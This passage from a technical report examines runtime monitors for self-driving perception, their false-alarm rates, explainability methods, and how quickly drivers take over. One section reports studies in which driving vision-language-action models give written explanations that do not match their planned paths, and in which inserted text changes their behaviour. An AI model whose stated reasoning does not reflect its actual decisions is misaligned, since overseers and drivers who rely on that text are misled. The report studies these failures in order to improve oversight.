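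They then calculated how many errors a perfect detector of unusual input would miss. The most favourable case was images of objects from classes the network had never learned, because the network always gets those wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in over half of the tests, and it did worse when the researchers blurred or brightened the images. A good score for detecting unusual input is therefore not evidence that a monitor catches errors. This also applies to street scenes, although the percentage does not, because the tests used small pictures of single objects.

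### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest monitor raises an alarm when the detector's confidence drops. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, which engineers measure with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *n* detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin, *c*ₖ, with the share of its detections that are right, *p*ₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · |*p*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

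Here *n*ₖ is the number of detections in bin *k*. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. One bin holds 600 boxes with an average score of 0.9, and 85 per cent of them are right. The other holds 400 boxes with an average score of 0.6, and half of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 per cent.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. It recommends temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to confidence scores. Engineers choose the constant using labelled data, so the quality of the correction depends on how closely those data match what the vehicle encounters on the road.

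Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters for two detectors on nuScenes. A correction fitted separately for each class cut the calibration error of the camera detector from 8.6 to 3.0 per cent and that of the lidar detector from 15.5 to 1.9 per cent. On artificially corrupted sensor data, the errors of the corrected detectors rose to 7.4 and 7.1 per cent. The team's own method also considers how closely each detected object resembles those in training, but it reduced these errors only to 7.2 and 6.9 per cent. It helped more when the team fitted the correction on data from Boston and tested the camera detector on data from Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

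Better calibration would still not reveal missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors in unfamiliar conditions. It concludes that the detectors fail mainly by missing objects, and that recalibration can correct their confidence scores while their accuracy keeps falling.

A simple alarm based on the detector's confidence can be misleading. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used a low maximum confidence score in a lidar frame as a sign that the detector had missed something, and this did worse than guessing. They suggest this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which gives the detector more chances to make one very confident detection.

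### Ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

An ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. All of them process the same frame, and the monitor measures how much their outputs differ. If four of six networks detect a pedestrian and two do not, the disagreement is a reason for caution that might not have been apparent from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses only one network, which it runs several times on the same frame with different parts switched off at random.

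Both methods multiply the computation for each frame, and neither improved calibration in the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues. With cameras, the ensemble of six had a calibration error of 9.1 per cent, against 8.6 for the single detector, and its average precision fell from 38 to 33. This was partly because the software that merged the outputs often grouped the boxes of neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones, into one. The team tested the merged scores, not whether disagreement within the ensemble would have been a useful alarm.

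Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty in an object's position. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres and the estimate is well calibrated, the object is within about 0.6 metres of the stated position 95 per cent of the time. The planner can use this uncertainty estimate directly, but only for objects that the module has detected.

### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new frame with the training data. One simple version uses a large general-purpose network to turn every training image into a list of several hundred numbers that describe its content. The average of these lists, *m*, represents a typical training image. For a new image with list *f*, the monitor computes the cosine similarity:

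*s* = (*f* · *m*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Engineers set a threshold that most ordinary images score above, and any image that scores below it raises an alarm.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this score and several more elaborate ones, with thresholds that let 95 per cent of ordinary images pass. The simple score detected 48 per cent of real street images with unexpected obstacles when it used features from the general detector Grounding DINO. A normalising flow, which learns which combinations of features are common, detected 84 per cent with the same features. It detected 96 per cent of images with real snow but only 65 per cent of those with real rain. It detected simulated raindrops on the lens easily, so a test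 with simulated rain alone would have overstated its ability.

All these figures were measured at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on ordinary images, which is one false alarm every two seconds at ten frames a second.

The same team tested whether the network makes more errors on unusual images. They ran a network trained to label every pixel in German street scenes on images from India, then discarded the images that the monitor rated least familiar. When they kept only the most familiar quarter, the network's score for overlap with the true regions rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. The monitor did identify riskier images, but discarding three-quarters of the images left most of the gap to a perfect score.

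Such a monitor is more useful to engineers than to the car. Ullrich and colleagues describe it as a continuous check on the assumptions developers built into their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends watching for slow changes as well as sudden ones, and using the results to trigger retraining and a revision of the safety case. If the share of unusual frames rises over several weeks, a company can infer that its cars are meeting conditions its data do not cover, even if many individual alarms are false.

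### Disagreement between sensors

A cross-check needs separate object lists. If radar reports something 40 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty lane, at least one is wrong. The monitor cannot determine which, because radar also picks up metal drain covers and overhead signs. Many modules combine the raw data from all sensors before detecting anything, so there are no separate lists to compare unless the developer adds a second detector. Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production cars.

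The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail together. Suppose a camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and a lidar misses 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person one time in a thousand. But if half the people the camera misses are behind parked vans, where lidar cannot detect them either, the joint rate is at least one in a hundred. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the joint rate at least tenfold.

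### Consistency over time

Real objects do not vanish from an open road or turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so a monitor can follow each tracked object and raise an alarm when the perception system reports such a change. In the Tempe crash, a limit of three class changes in two seconds would have triggered an alarm at least 2.6 seconds before impact, while the car still had room to stop. That limit is easy to propose in hindsight. Perception systems often reclassify distant objects harmlessly, so Uber would have had to measure how many alarms the limit caused on an ordinary trip.

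Monitors can also track activity inside the perception network. Yatbaz and colleagues built one that summarises the detector's internal activity in each lidar frame and feeds four successive summaries, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small second network. This second network learns from labelled recordings which patterns accompany a missed object, so it is trained on actual errors. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

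When both monitors were set to catch 95 per cent of errors, the four-frame version raised false alarms on 76 per cent of error-free frames, compared with 82 per cent for a single-frame monitor. At that setting, the four-frame version flagged nearly four-fifths of all frames. When it was set to catch half the errors, its false-alarm rate was 24 per cent, and about one in four flagged frames contained an error. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using it to supplement other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

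### Results on driving data

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a similar monitor for camera detectors, using features from several layers of the network. On BDD100K, a large and varied driving dataset, it flagged 87 per cent of the frames in which one detector missed a road user and 97 per cent of those in which another did. They do not report the false-alarm rate, so these figures are hard to judge, because a monitor that flagged every frame would catch every error.

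They do report the chance that the monitor gives a frame with an error a higher alarm score than a frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor scored 0.80 for the first detector and 0.72 for the second, close to the 0.70 of the lidar monitor that raised many false alarms. A classifier that used only the detectors' confidence scores reached 0.80 and 0.70, so these scores can help identify frames with errors if a second network is trained to interpret them.

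| Study | Target | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues, obstacles | Unusual input | 84% | 5% of ordinary images |
| Keser and colleagues, real rain | Unusual input | 65% | 5% of ordinary images |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict setting | Missed objects | 50% | 24% of error-free frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, sensitive setting | Missed objects | 95% | 76% of error-free frames |
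| Keser and Knoll, BDD100K | Missed objects | 87% and 97% | Not reported |

Detecting unusual input looks much easier than detecting errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared monitors for each purpose on the same task, though with everyday photographs instead of driving data. The detector found 64 per cent of the people in all the images, and 84.5 per cent in the images accepted as safe by a monitor trained on the detector's own failures. With three standard out-of-distribution monitors, the figure was only about 65 per cent, so they barely helped. A monitor meant to protect pedestrians should therefore be trained on cases where the detector missed them.

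### Checking the operational design domain

An ODD check compares readings with written limits. The car gets its position from the map, its speed from the wheels and the amount of rain from a windscreen sensor. It can use its heading and the time to calculate whether the sun is low and straight ahead. The check must trigger before the car reaches a limit, because stopping or handing over control takes time.

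These checks are easy to understand and test, but they are coarse. A car can be within every limit and still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to relate dangerous misperceptions to ODD conditions. The paper notes that the monitor would be unnecessary if perception worked reliably throughout the ODD, as it ideally should. If engineers find that most dangerous errors happen in one condition, such as wet roads at dusk, removing that condition from the ODD may protect people better than an alarm.

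### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car makes 10 perception decisions a second, and one in every 100,000 is a dangerous error, or about one every 2 hours and 47 minutes. Suppose also that its monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of correct decisions, which is far better than the published monitors for missed objects do.

In 100,000 decisions, the monitor produces on average 0.95 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. It therefore raises an alarm about every 10 seconds, and about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change that proportion, because the false alarms come from the huge number of correct decisions.

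One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million decisions, or every 28 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is likely to be there in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, a run of three false alarms occurs about every 80 seconds.

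Engineers can also set a stricter threshold, which might, for example, cut false alarms to 0.01 per cent of correct decisions and catch 60 per cent of dangerous errors.

| Setting | Dangerous errors caught | Time between false alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95% | 10 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three in a row, independent false alarms | 86% | 28 hours | 9 in 10 |
| Three in a row, false alarms that persist | 86% | 80 seconds | 1 in 150 |
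| Stricter threshold | 60% | 17 minutes | 1 in 18 |

The 86 per cent figure is calculated for an error that lasts exactly three frames, with an independent 95 per cent chance of detection in each (0.95³). The monitor has more chances to catch a longer error, but an error that lasts only one or two frames never triggers the alarm. Waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. The stricter threshold adds no delay, but it lets through eight times as many dangerous errors as the original setting.

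A company that reports the 28-hour figure should therefore use recorded drives to show how its false alarms cluster. A person can be part of the response if false alarms come 28 hours apart, but not if they come every 80 seconds, because drivers soon stop reacting to alarms that are nearly always false, and remote staff could not answer a request from every car every minute or so.

### Slowing down, widening margins and stopping

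The car can respond by itself to alarms that are too frequent or too urgent for a person to handle. The mildest response is to slow down. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 10 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 6 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives the detector more frames to correct an error. Slowing down needlessly does little harm on a quiet street, but on a motorway it can surprise the drivers behind.

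The planner can also widen its margins. It might pass an uncertain object at 2 metres instead of 1, keep an object in memory for a second after the detections stop, or plan for both a pedestrian and a cyclist when the label keeps changing. This approach would have suited the Tempe case, but it doesn't help when the module fails to detect an object at all.

The strongest response to a monitor's alarm is to stop in a minimal risk condition. Keser and Knoll list this as a possible reaction, along with asking the driver to take over. Stopping can itself be dangerous. If a car brakes as hard as it can and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car will hit the first even if it brakes equally hard. A car that has stopped in a tunnel or on a level crossing is in danger for as long as it stays there, and one in a narrow street may block an ambulance.

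To stop somewhere better, such as the hard shoulder, the car must find the lane markings and a gap in traffic using the same perception module that raised the alarm. The car may also misjudge its own situation, as a Cruise driverless taxi did in San Francisco in 2023 when it dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it while pulling over. Some designs include a simpler backup system for reaching a stopping place, with its own sensors and a stored path.

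Engineers can work out when a stop is justified. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping reduces expected harm only if

*p* × (harm avoided) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from a needless stop).

If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, stopping for every alarm is justified only when a necessary stop prevents about 1,000 times the harm that a needless stop causes, but if one in 18 is real, 17 times is enough. Slowing down on weak evidence and stopping only on strong evidence therefore makes sense, as does using different thresholds for city streets and motorways. Uber's one-second pause prevented even gentle braking.

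### Errors that no monitor catches

Runtime monitors can all miss an error that comes from the training labels. Suppose a detector's developers left wheelchair users unlabelled in the training images. On a clear afternoon, a woman in a wheelchair crosses the road ahead, and the network treats her as background. It draws no box around her, so there is no low confidence score to flag. Every network in the ensemble learned from the same labels, so they all miss her and don't disagree. The out-of-distribution score is normal because the training images contained many wheelchair users on similar streets. Lidar points land on her, but the lidar network also learned to ignore that shape. A check for consistency between frames finds nothing wrong because she is missing from every frame, and the weather is within the ODD.

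In this case a single decision about labels defeats all of these monitors, although the table at the start of this section describes them as if each had its own weakness. Adding more monitors of the same kind would therefore not help. A much cruder check might help, such as a rule that the car must not drive into any solid group of lidar points, whatever its class. But that rule would also make the car brake for steam and blowing leaves, so developers are tempted to switch such checks off.

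Aviation researchers are trying to detect this kind of error from inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that a network can give a confident output for a valid-looking image even when the internal features that normally support that output are absent, and proposes discarding such outputs. This could catch confident answers that have the wrong basis, but engineers must first establish which features the network relies on, which is easier for a runway than for everything a car may meet in a street.

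In the invented example, the monitor misses 5 per cent of the dangerous errors, which is one missed error every 56 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 180 missed errors a day.

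## Explainability: what an explanation lets an overseer do

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian and no runtime monitor raises an alarm, people usually learn of the error from a near miss or a crash, and then want to know why it happened. The International Transport Forum uses the ISO definition of explainability, under which an AI system is explainable if it can present the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. The Forum recommends designing systems so that people can trace specific decisions to specific inputs, which should prevent known risks from recurring.

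An explanation can be a coloured image, a sentence on a dashboard or a log file. Which form helps depends on who needs the explanation and how soon.

| Person | What this person needs to know | By when | Useful form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Whether the car will react to what is ahead | Before it is too late to brake | Simple display of detected objects |
| Remote assistant | What the car cannot resolve, and what is around it | While the car waits | A specific question with unmarked camera images |
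| Engineer | What caused the error and which other cases it affects | Before the next software release | Intermediate outputs, counterfactual tests |
| Investigator | What the system detected and why it acted as it did | Within months, from data saved at the time | Time-stamped records, a rerun of the software |

A display of detected objects leaves out any pedestrian the car has missed, so the driver has to compare the screen with the road to notice the error. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during a two-second glance at the screen. The display is therefore better for learning over several weeks what the car tends to miss than for catching a particular error.

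A remote assistant has more time but depends on what the car sends. Suppose the assistant must decide whether a car may pass a parked lorry, and the car sends an image with boxes around the detected objects. The assistant will tend to look at the boxes. A person the network missed has no box, so the assistant also needs the unmarked image.

### Explaining a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car fails to detect a woman carrying a large umbrella on a wet evening, and she jumps back onto the kerb. She complains to the company, and an engineer finds the recording.

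The engineer starts with the intermediate outputs, the results each stage of the software passes to the next. The camera network had proposed a box around the woman, but the software discarded it because its score of 0.22 was below the 0.5 threshold. The fault is therefore in detection, and the engineer does not need to examine tracking or planning. This check takes minutes but requires the software to log discarded boxes.

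A saliency map shows which pixels most affect an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score *y* changes when the brightness of pixel *xᵢ* changes slightly:

*Sᵢ* = |∂*y* / ∂*xᵢ*|

The engineer has to choose an output to explain. A missed pedestrian has no output, so the engineer has to explain the score of the discarded box instead. The map is brightest around the umbrella and the woman's legs, but it does not show whether the umbrella raised or lowered the score, because the formula drops the sign.

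A concept-based explanation tests how a concept that people can name affects the network's score. The engineer collects 100 images of people with umbrellas and 100 without, and finds the direction *v* that best separates the two groups in the network's internal values *h*. The product ∇ₕ*y* · *v* estimates how the score changes as the image becomes more "umbrella-like". Here it is negative, so umbrellas seem to lower the score. But if most of the umbrella images also show rain, *v* may represent rain instead. The method is also limited to concepts that somebody has thought of.

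A counterfactual test changes the input and runs the network again. When the engineer edits out the umbrella, the score rises to 0.81. As a control, the engineer removes a patch of wall of the same size, and the score is almost unchanged at 0.24. The umbrella was therefore a cause of this miss.

To find out how common the problem is, the engineer runs the detector on 200 recorded pedestrians with umbrellas and 200 without, all filmed in the rain. It misses 50 of those with umbrellas and 12 of those without. These counts are more useful than the coloured map because they justify collecting more training images of people with umbrellas and give the engineer a baseline for comparison after retraining.

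*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) systematically reviews such methods and sorts them into five groups: models designed to be interpretable, simpler models that imitate a complex one, monitoring, auxiliary explanations and validation. The paper concludes that explainable AI is essential for meeting the requirements for trustworthy AI, though this holds only if the explanations are correct.

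### Checking that an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. It can be convincing without being faithful. People expect a pedestrian detector to respond to the outline of a pedestrian, so a saliency map that highlights the outline looks right even if the network relied on something else.

An early test exposed this problem in saliency maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change greatly. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, because these methods act essentially as edge detectors. A third method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, produced maps in which the outline of a bird in the test image remained visible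 throughout. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed greatly, so these two methods passed the test.

The researchers also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. A map for such a network should not highlight the features that distinguish the real classes, because those features don't help predict random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors. A method that fails either test is useless for finding faults in a network, but passing both shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

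Counterfactual tests are a more direct check, provided the edit changes only what it should. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs for erasing objects from driving images. Five annotators rated the results, and the best program scored 4.61 out of 5, probably because it also removed shadows and reflections. The team still had to discard some scenes, such as those where the red glow of a removed car's tail lights remained on the road.

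### Driving models that explain themselves in words

Some end-to-end systems are vision-language-action models, which generate text about the scene and a path for the car. A model might output a sentence about slowing for a pedestrian and then a path that slows down. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs both come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Even in these designs, the text looks like the reason for the path.

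Manalu and colleagues tested four models by editing their text while keeping the images the same. One edit deleted the text, and another rewrote the driving decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right. They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table gives the difference as a share of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. The last column counts cases in which the unedited text mentioned left or right and the path ended on that side.

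| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | About 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text matched its path about nine times in ten, although changing the decision in the text had less effect than deleting the text. A driver could use such text to predict which way the car will go, but an engineer could not rely on it to find the cause of a bad manoeuvre, because something else may have caused both the text and the path.

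Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's written decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, so the text had some influence, but the direction in the text predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance. The test may understate how well the text predicts small manoeuvres, since a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane ends up roughly where it began. Even so, a driver should not rely on the text to predict where the car will go.

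When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object named as a reason in a model's text, the new text no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it shows that the text depends on the images. However, the new path did not always match the new text.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in the CARLA simulator. They inserted a text that had made ORION brake into every step of another drive, which shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text therefore influenced the car, but not through its meaning. Without such tests, ORION would have looked the most trustworthy of the three models, because its text agreed best with its driving.

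The meaning of the inserted text affected how Alpamayo-1.5 drove. On an empty road, repeatedly inserting text about a car ahead left the simulated vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the text's effect, because Alpamayo learned from real images and probably interprets simulated ones less well, which gives the text more influence. This would help explain why the text had only a moderate effect on real images in the other study.

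A model's written explanation can also omit the most important object. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned the person in 25 per cent of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 76 per cent. An engineer cannot conclude from such an omission that the model failed to detect the person, because the planned path may still respond to them.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which parts of a scene affected the car. It counts an object as an active cause if removing it during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because they could affect the car by stepping into the road, and a parked car well out of the way is a distractor. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that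 answered better did not predict paths more accurately when the researchers changed the scene, although with so few models the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The reference answers also took considerable work, because reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of the scene descriptions that a language model had drafted.

The text could serve as an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies checking during driving whether a model's text and path agree. If the text mentions stopping while the path continues at full speed, something is wrong. But if a model misses the woman with the umbrella, its text may describe a clear road and its path may continue straight ahead, so the two agree and the check raises no alarm.

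### Prediction and trust

Kuznietsov and colleagues hope explanations will bring users' trust into line with what the car can do. For this to happen, trust has to fall in situations the car handles badly. Researchers cannot detect this by only asking drivers how much they trust the car, because a fluent explanation may raise trust in every situation.

A better study tests whether drivers can predict failures. Suppose researchers show drivers short videos that stop just before the car reaches a pedestrian, and ask whether it will brake. Adding an explanation raises the share of normal stops that drivers predict correctly from 80 to 95 per cent, but lowers the share of failures they predict from 60 to 40 per cent. If one video in 100 shows a failure, overall accuracy rises from 80 to 94 per cent, even though drivers miss more of the cases in which they would have to act.

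A study would need nearly 200 drivers, half of them given explanations, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop from 60 to 40 per cent if each driver sees one failure. Researchers interested in takeovers should also measure how quickly drivers brake after the car fails to detect someone and how often they take over needlessly, because an explanation does not improve oversight if it makes drivers brake whether or not there is a hazard.

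Good reasoning in a model's text is also a poor guide to how well the car is driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. When people evaluated a driving model for the study, better reasoning did not consistently go with a better path. Gammelli and Pavone then trained a model for faithfulness, which improved by 4 per cent over the best existing alignment method and 18 per cent over training on path errors. These gains are useful, but they do not make the text reliable enough for a driver to act on.

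### Japan's paper on end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system may not record the kind of labels that investigators used to reconstruct the Tempe crash. Japan raised this problem in a paper dated 2 October 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving systems.

According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan says end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. Japan is also concerned that people have little insight into how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It proposes that the group first identify the main issues, then discuss them and consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and finally amend the rules.

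Japan has a practical reason to raise the matter now. James (2025) reported that the software company Tier IV planned to introduce an end-to-end system at 50 locations across Japan from early 2026. Concern at the UN dates back to at least 2022, when a French delegate stressed the importance of being able to check that AI systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

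Reproducibility is the easier problem. Some models use random numbers to generate a path, so the same images can lead to different paths. Nguyen and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed and fed Alpamayo-1.5's own text back to it as a control, and its predicted distances did not change. When they let the simulated car drive on, the control runs ended up 0.6 metres apart on average after 5.9 seconds. Investigators should therefore rerun the model on the recorded sensor data instead of recreating the whole drive. To do this, they need the exact version of the network, its inputs, any stored memory of earlier frames and the random numbers.

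Finding the root cause is harder, because an exact rerun only repeats the error. Investigators can use counterfactual edits, such as removing an umbrella, to find out what in the scene contributed to the error. To learn why the network handled umbrellas badly, they also need records of its training data and labels.

Under the draft terms of reference, the group that takes over this work has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be technology-neutral. A requirement that applies only to end-to-end systems would be hard to reconcile with that condition, but the group could instead require every manufacturer to make a recorded decision reproducible, whatever the design of its software. A separate UN group on AI, whose draft reference document lists end-to-end systems among the uses of AI in driving, is due to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

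### Whether records and tests are enough

Some would reply that accountability does not require a full explanation. Courts judge human drivers by comparing evidence of what they did with what a careful driver would have done, without examining their brains. The UN rules adopted in June take a similar approach. Emirates 24/7's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* reports that they require in-service monitoring and a data storage system in every automated vehicle. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026) describes an earlier draft under which the recorder would store speed, distances to nearby people and objects, and camera images.

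An authority can usually decide who is responsible for a crash without an explanation of the network's internal workings. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, uses the imaginary case of Molly, a young girl hit while crossing a road alone. If the camera images show Molly in plain view for four seconds and the speed record shows no braking, an authority can conclude that the car drove worse than a careful person would have, without knowing which of the network's weights were to blame.

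The car's software estimates the distances to nearby people, so if it missed Molly, the record may contain no distance to her. An investigator who had only this processed data would not see that she was there. The investigator therefore also needs the camera images, and the lidar data if the car has it.

Records are less helpful for preventing the next crash, because they describe a single event. If the company does not know whether the car failed to detect Molly because of her height, her coat or the low sun, it cannot tell which other children are at risk. Engineers can narrow this down with behavioural tests. For example, they could rerun the recorded scene with 100 variations in clothing, height and light. If the car fails to detect the child in 60 of the 70 variations with low sun and in none of the other 30, an authority has good grounds to keep the fleet off the road when the sun is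 low, even though nobody can yet explain what happens inside the network.

Such tests require access to the network, which usually only the manufacturer has. As with simulated tests before release, the authority should be able to choose the variations itself and have them run on the exact software version that was in the car.

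## Oversight from the driver's seat

Engineers can rerun a recorded scene to learn which pedestrians a car tends to fail to detect, but only after the car has failed to detect at least one. A person in the driver's seat can brake before that first failure causes a collision. To do so, they have to be watching the road, realise that the car will not react and have enough distance left to stop.

### Three roles in the same seat

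A driver using driver assistance watches the road and supervises the car at all times. The fallback user of an ADS may do something else but must be ready to drive when the system issues a takeover request. A safety driver is an employee who supervises an unfinished ADS during tests. The safety driver's task resembles that of a driver using driver assistance, except that the system does all the driving and the company expects it to fail.

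| Role | What this person must notice alone | What the system announces |
|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance | Missed or misplaced objects; any limit the system cannot detect | Failures and limits it detects; signs that the driver is inattentive |
| Fallback user | In principle nothing, while the ADS is driving | A request to take over |
| Safety driver | Every dangerous error | Whatever alerts the developer has built |

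Authorities approve driver assistance systems under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which allows a system to have limits it cannot detect. The manufacturer must document each such limit and convince the authority that the car is safe despite it. In practice, much of that argument depends on the driver recognising the limit without any signal.

A fallback user offers no dependable protection against undetected perception errors. If an ADS misses a pedestrian, the error will not trigger a request for help, and the user may be reading because the manufacturer has told them they need not watch the road.

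### How much time there is

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, towards an obstacle that becomes visible at 150 metres. If *R* is that distance, *v* the speed and *a* the braking, the time left before the driver has to brake is

*t* = (*R* − *v*² / 2*a*) / *v*.

Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 55 metres to stop. The other 95 metres give the driver 3.4 seconds to notice the obstacle, realise that the car will not stop on its own and press the brake. Small changes in conditions use up much of that time.

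| Situation | Braking distance | Time to notice, understand and act |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, visible at 150 m | 55 m | 3.4 s |
| 100 km/h, wet road, braking at 5 m/s² | 77 m | 2.6 s |
| 130 km/h, visible at 150 m | 93 m | 1.6 s |
| 100 km/h at night, visible at 80 m | 55 m | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h, visible at 40 m | 14 m | 1.9 s |

Even these figures overstate the time available to a driver who supervises a system, because the first sign of a missed obstacle is that the car does not slow down when it normally would. A car that usually brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² would start braking 129 metres from the obstacle, 0.8 seconds after it comes into view. The driver cannot notice the missing deceleration before then, which leaves 2.6 seconds. If the car usually brakes later and harder, at 4 m/s², only 1.5 seconds remain. A manufacturer can therefore give drivers more time to catch errors by making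 ordinary braking start earlier.

A driver could also brake at every obstacle without waiting to see what the car does. This would be safe, but the driver would gain little from the system, so most drivers learn to wait.

### Announced takeovers and silent errors

Most research on takeovers measures how long people take to respond after the car asks them to drive. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or other device.

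With an average of 2.7 seconds, about one driver in five needs more than 3.4 seconds, assuming individual times have a standard deviation of one second and follow the usual skewed (log-normal) distribution. The measured time also ends with the driver's first response, such as touching the brake, and that response may be too weak or in the wrong direction.

Drivers take much longer to resume control when there is no urgency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready, which took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These times are a better guide to how much warning an ADS should give before a planned handover, such as at the end of a motorway, because a driver who reacts quickly to an alarm may still not know what is in the next lane.

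None of these times applies directly to an undetected perception error, because they are measured from an alarm, which such an error does not trigger. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied that case on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Their 76 participants supervised a highly reliable car for up to 30 minutes before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

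With 76 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 39 per cent. Participants may also have trusted the car more than they would on a public road, because they knew researchers had arranged the drive. Still, the drivers who crashed had seen the object in time and expected the car to deal with it, so making them look at the road would not have helped.

### Vigilance and automation bias

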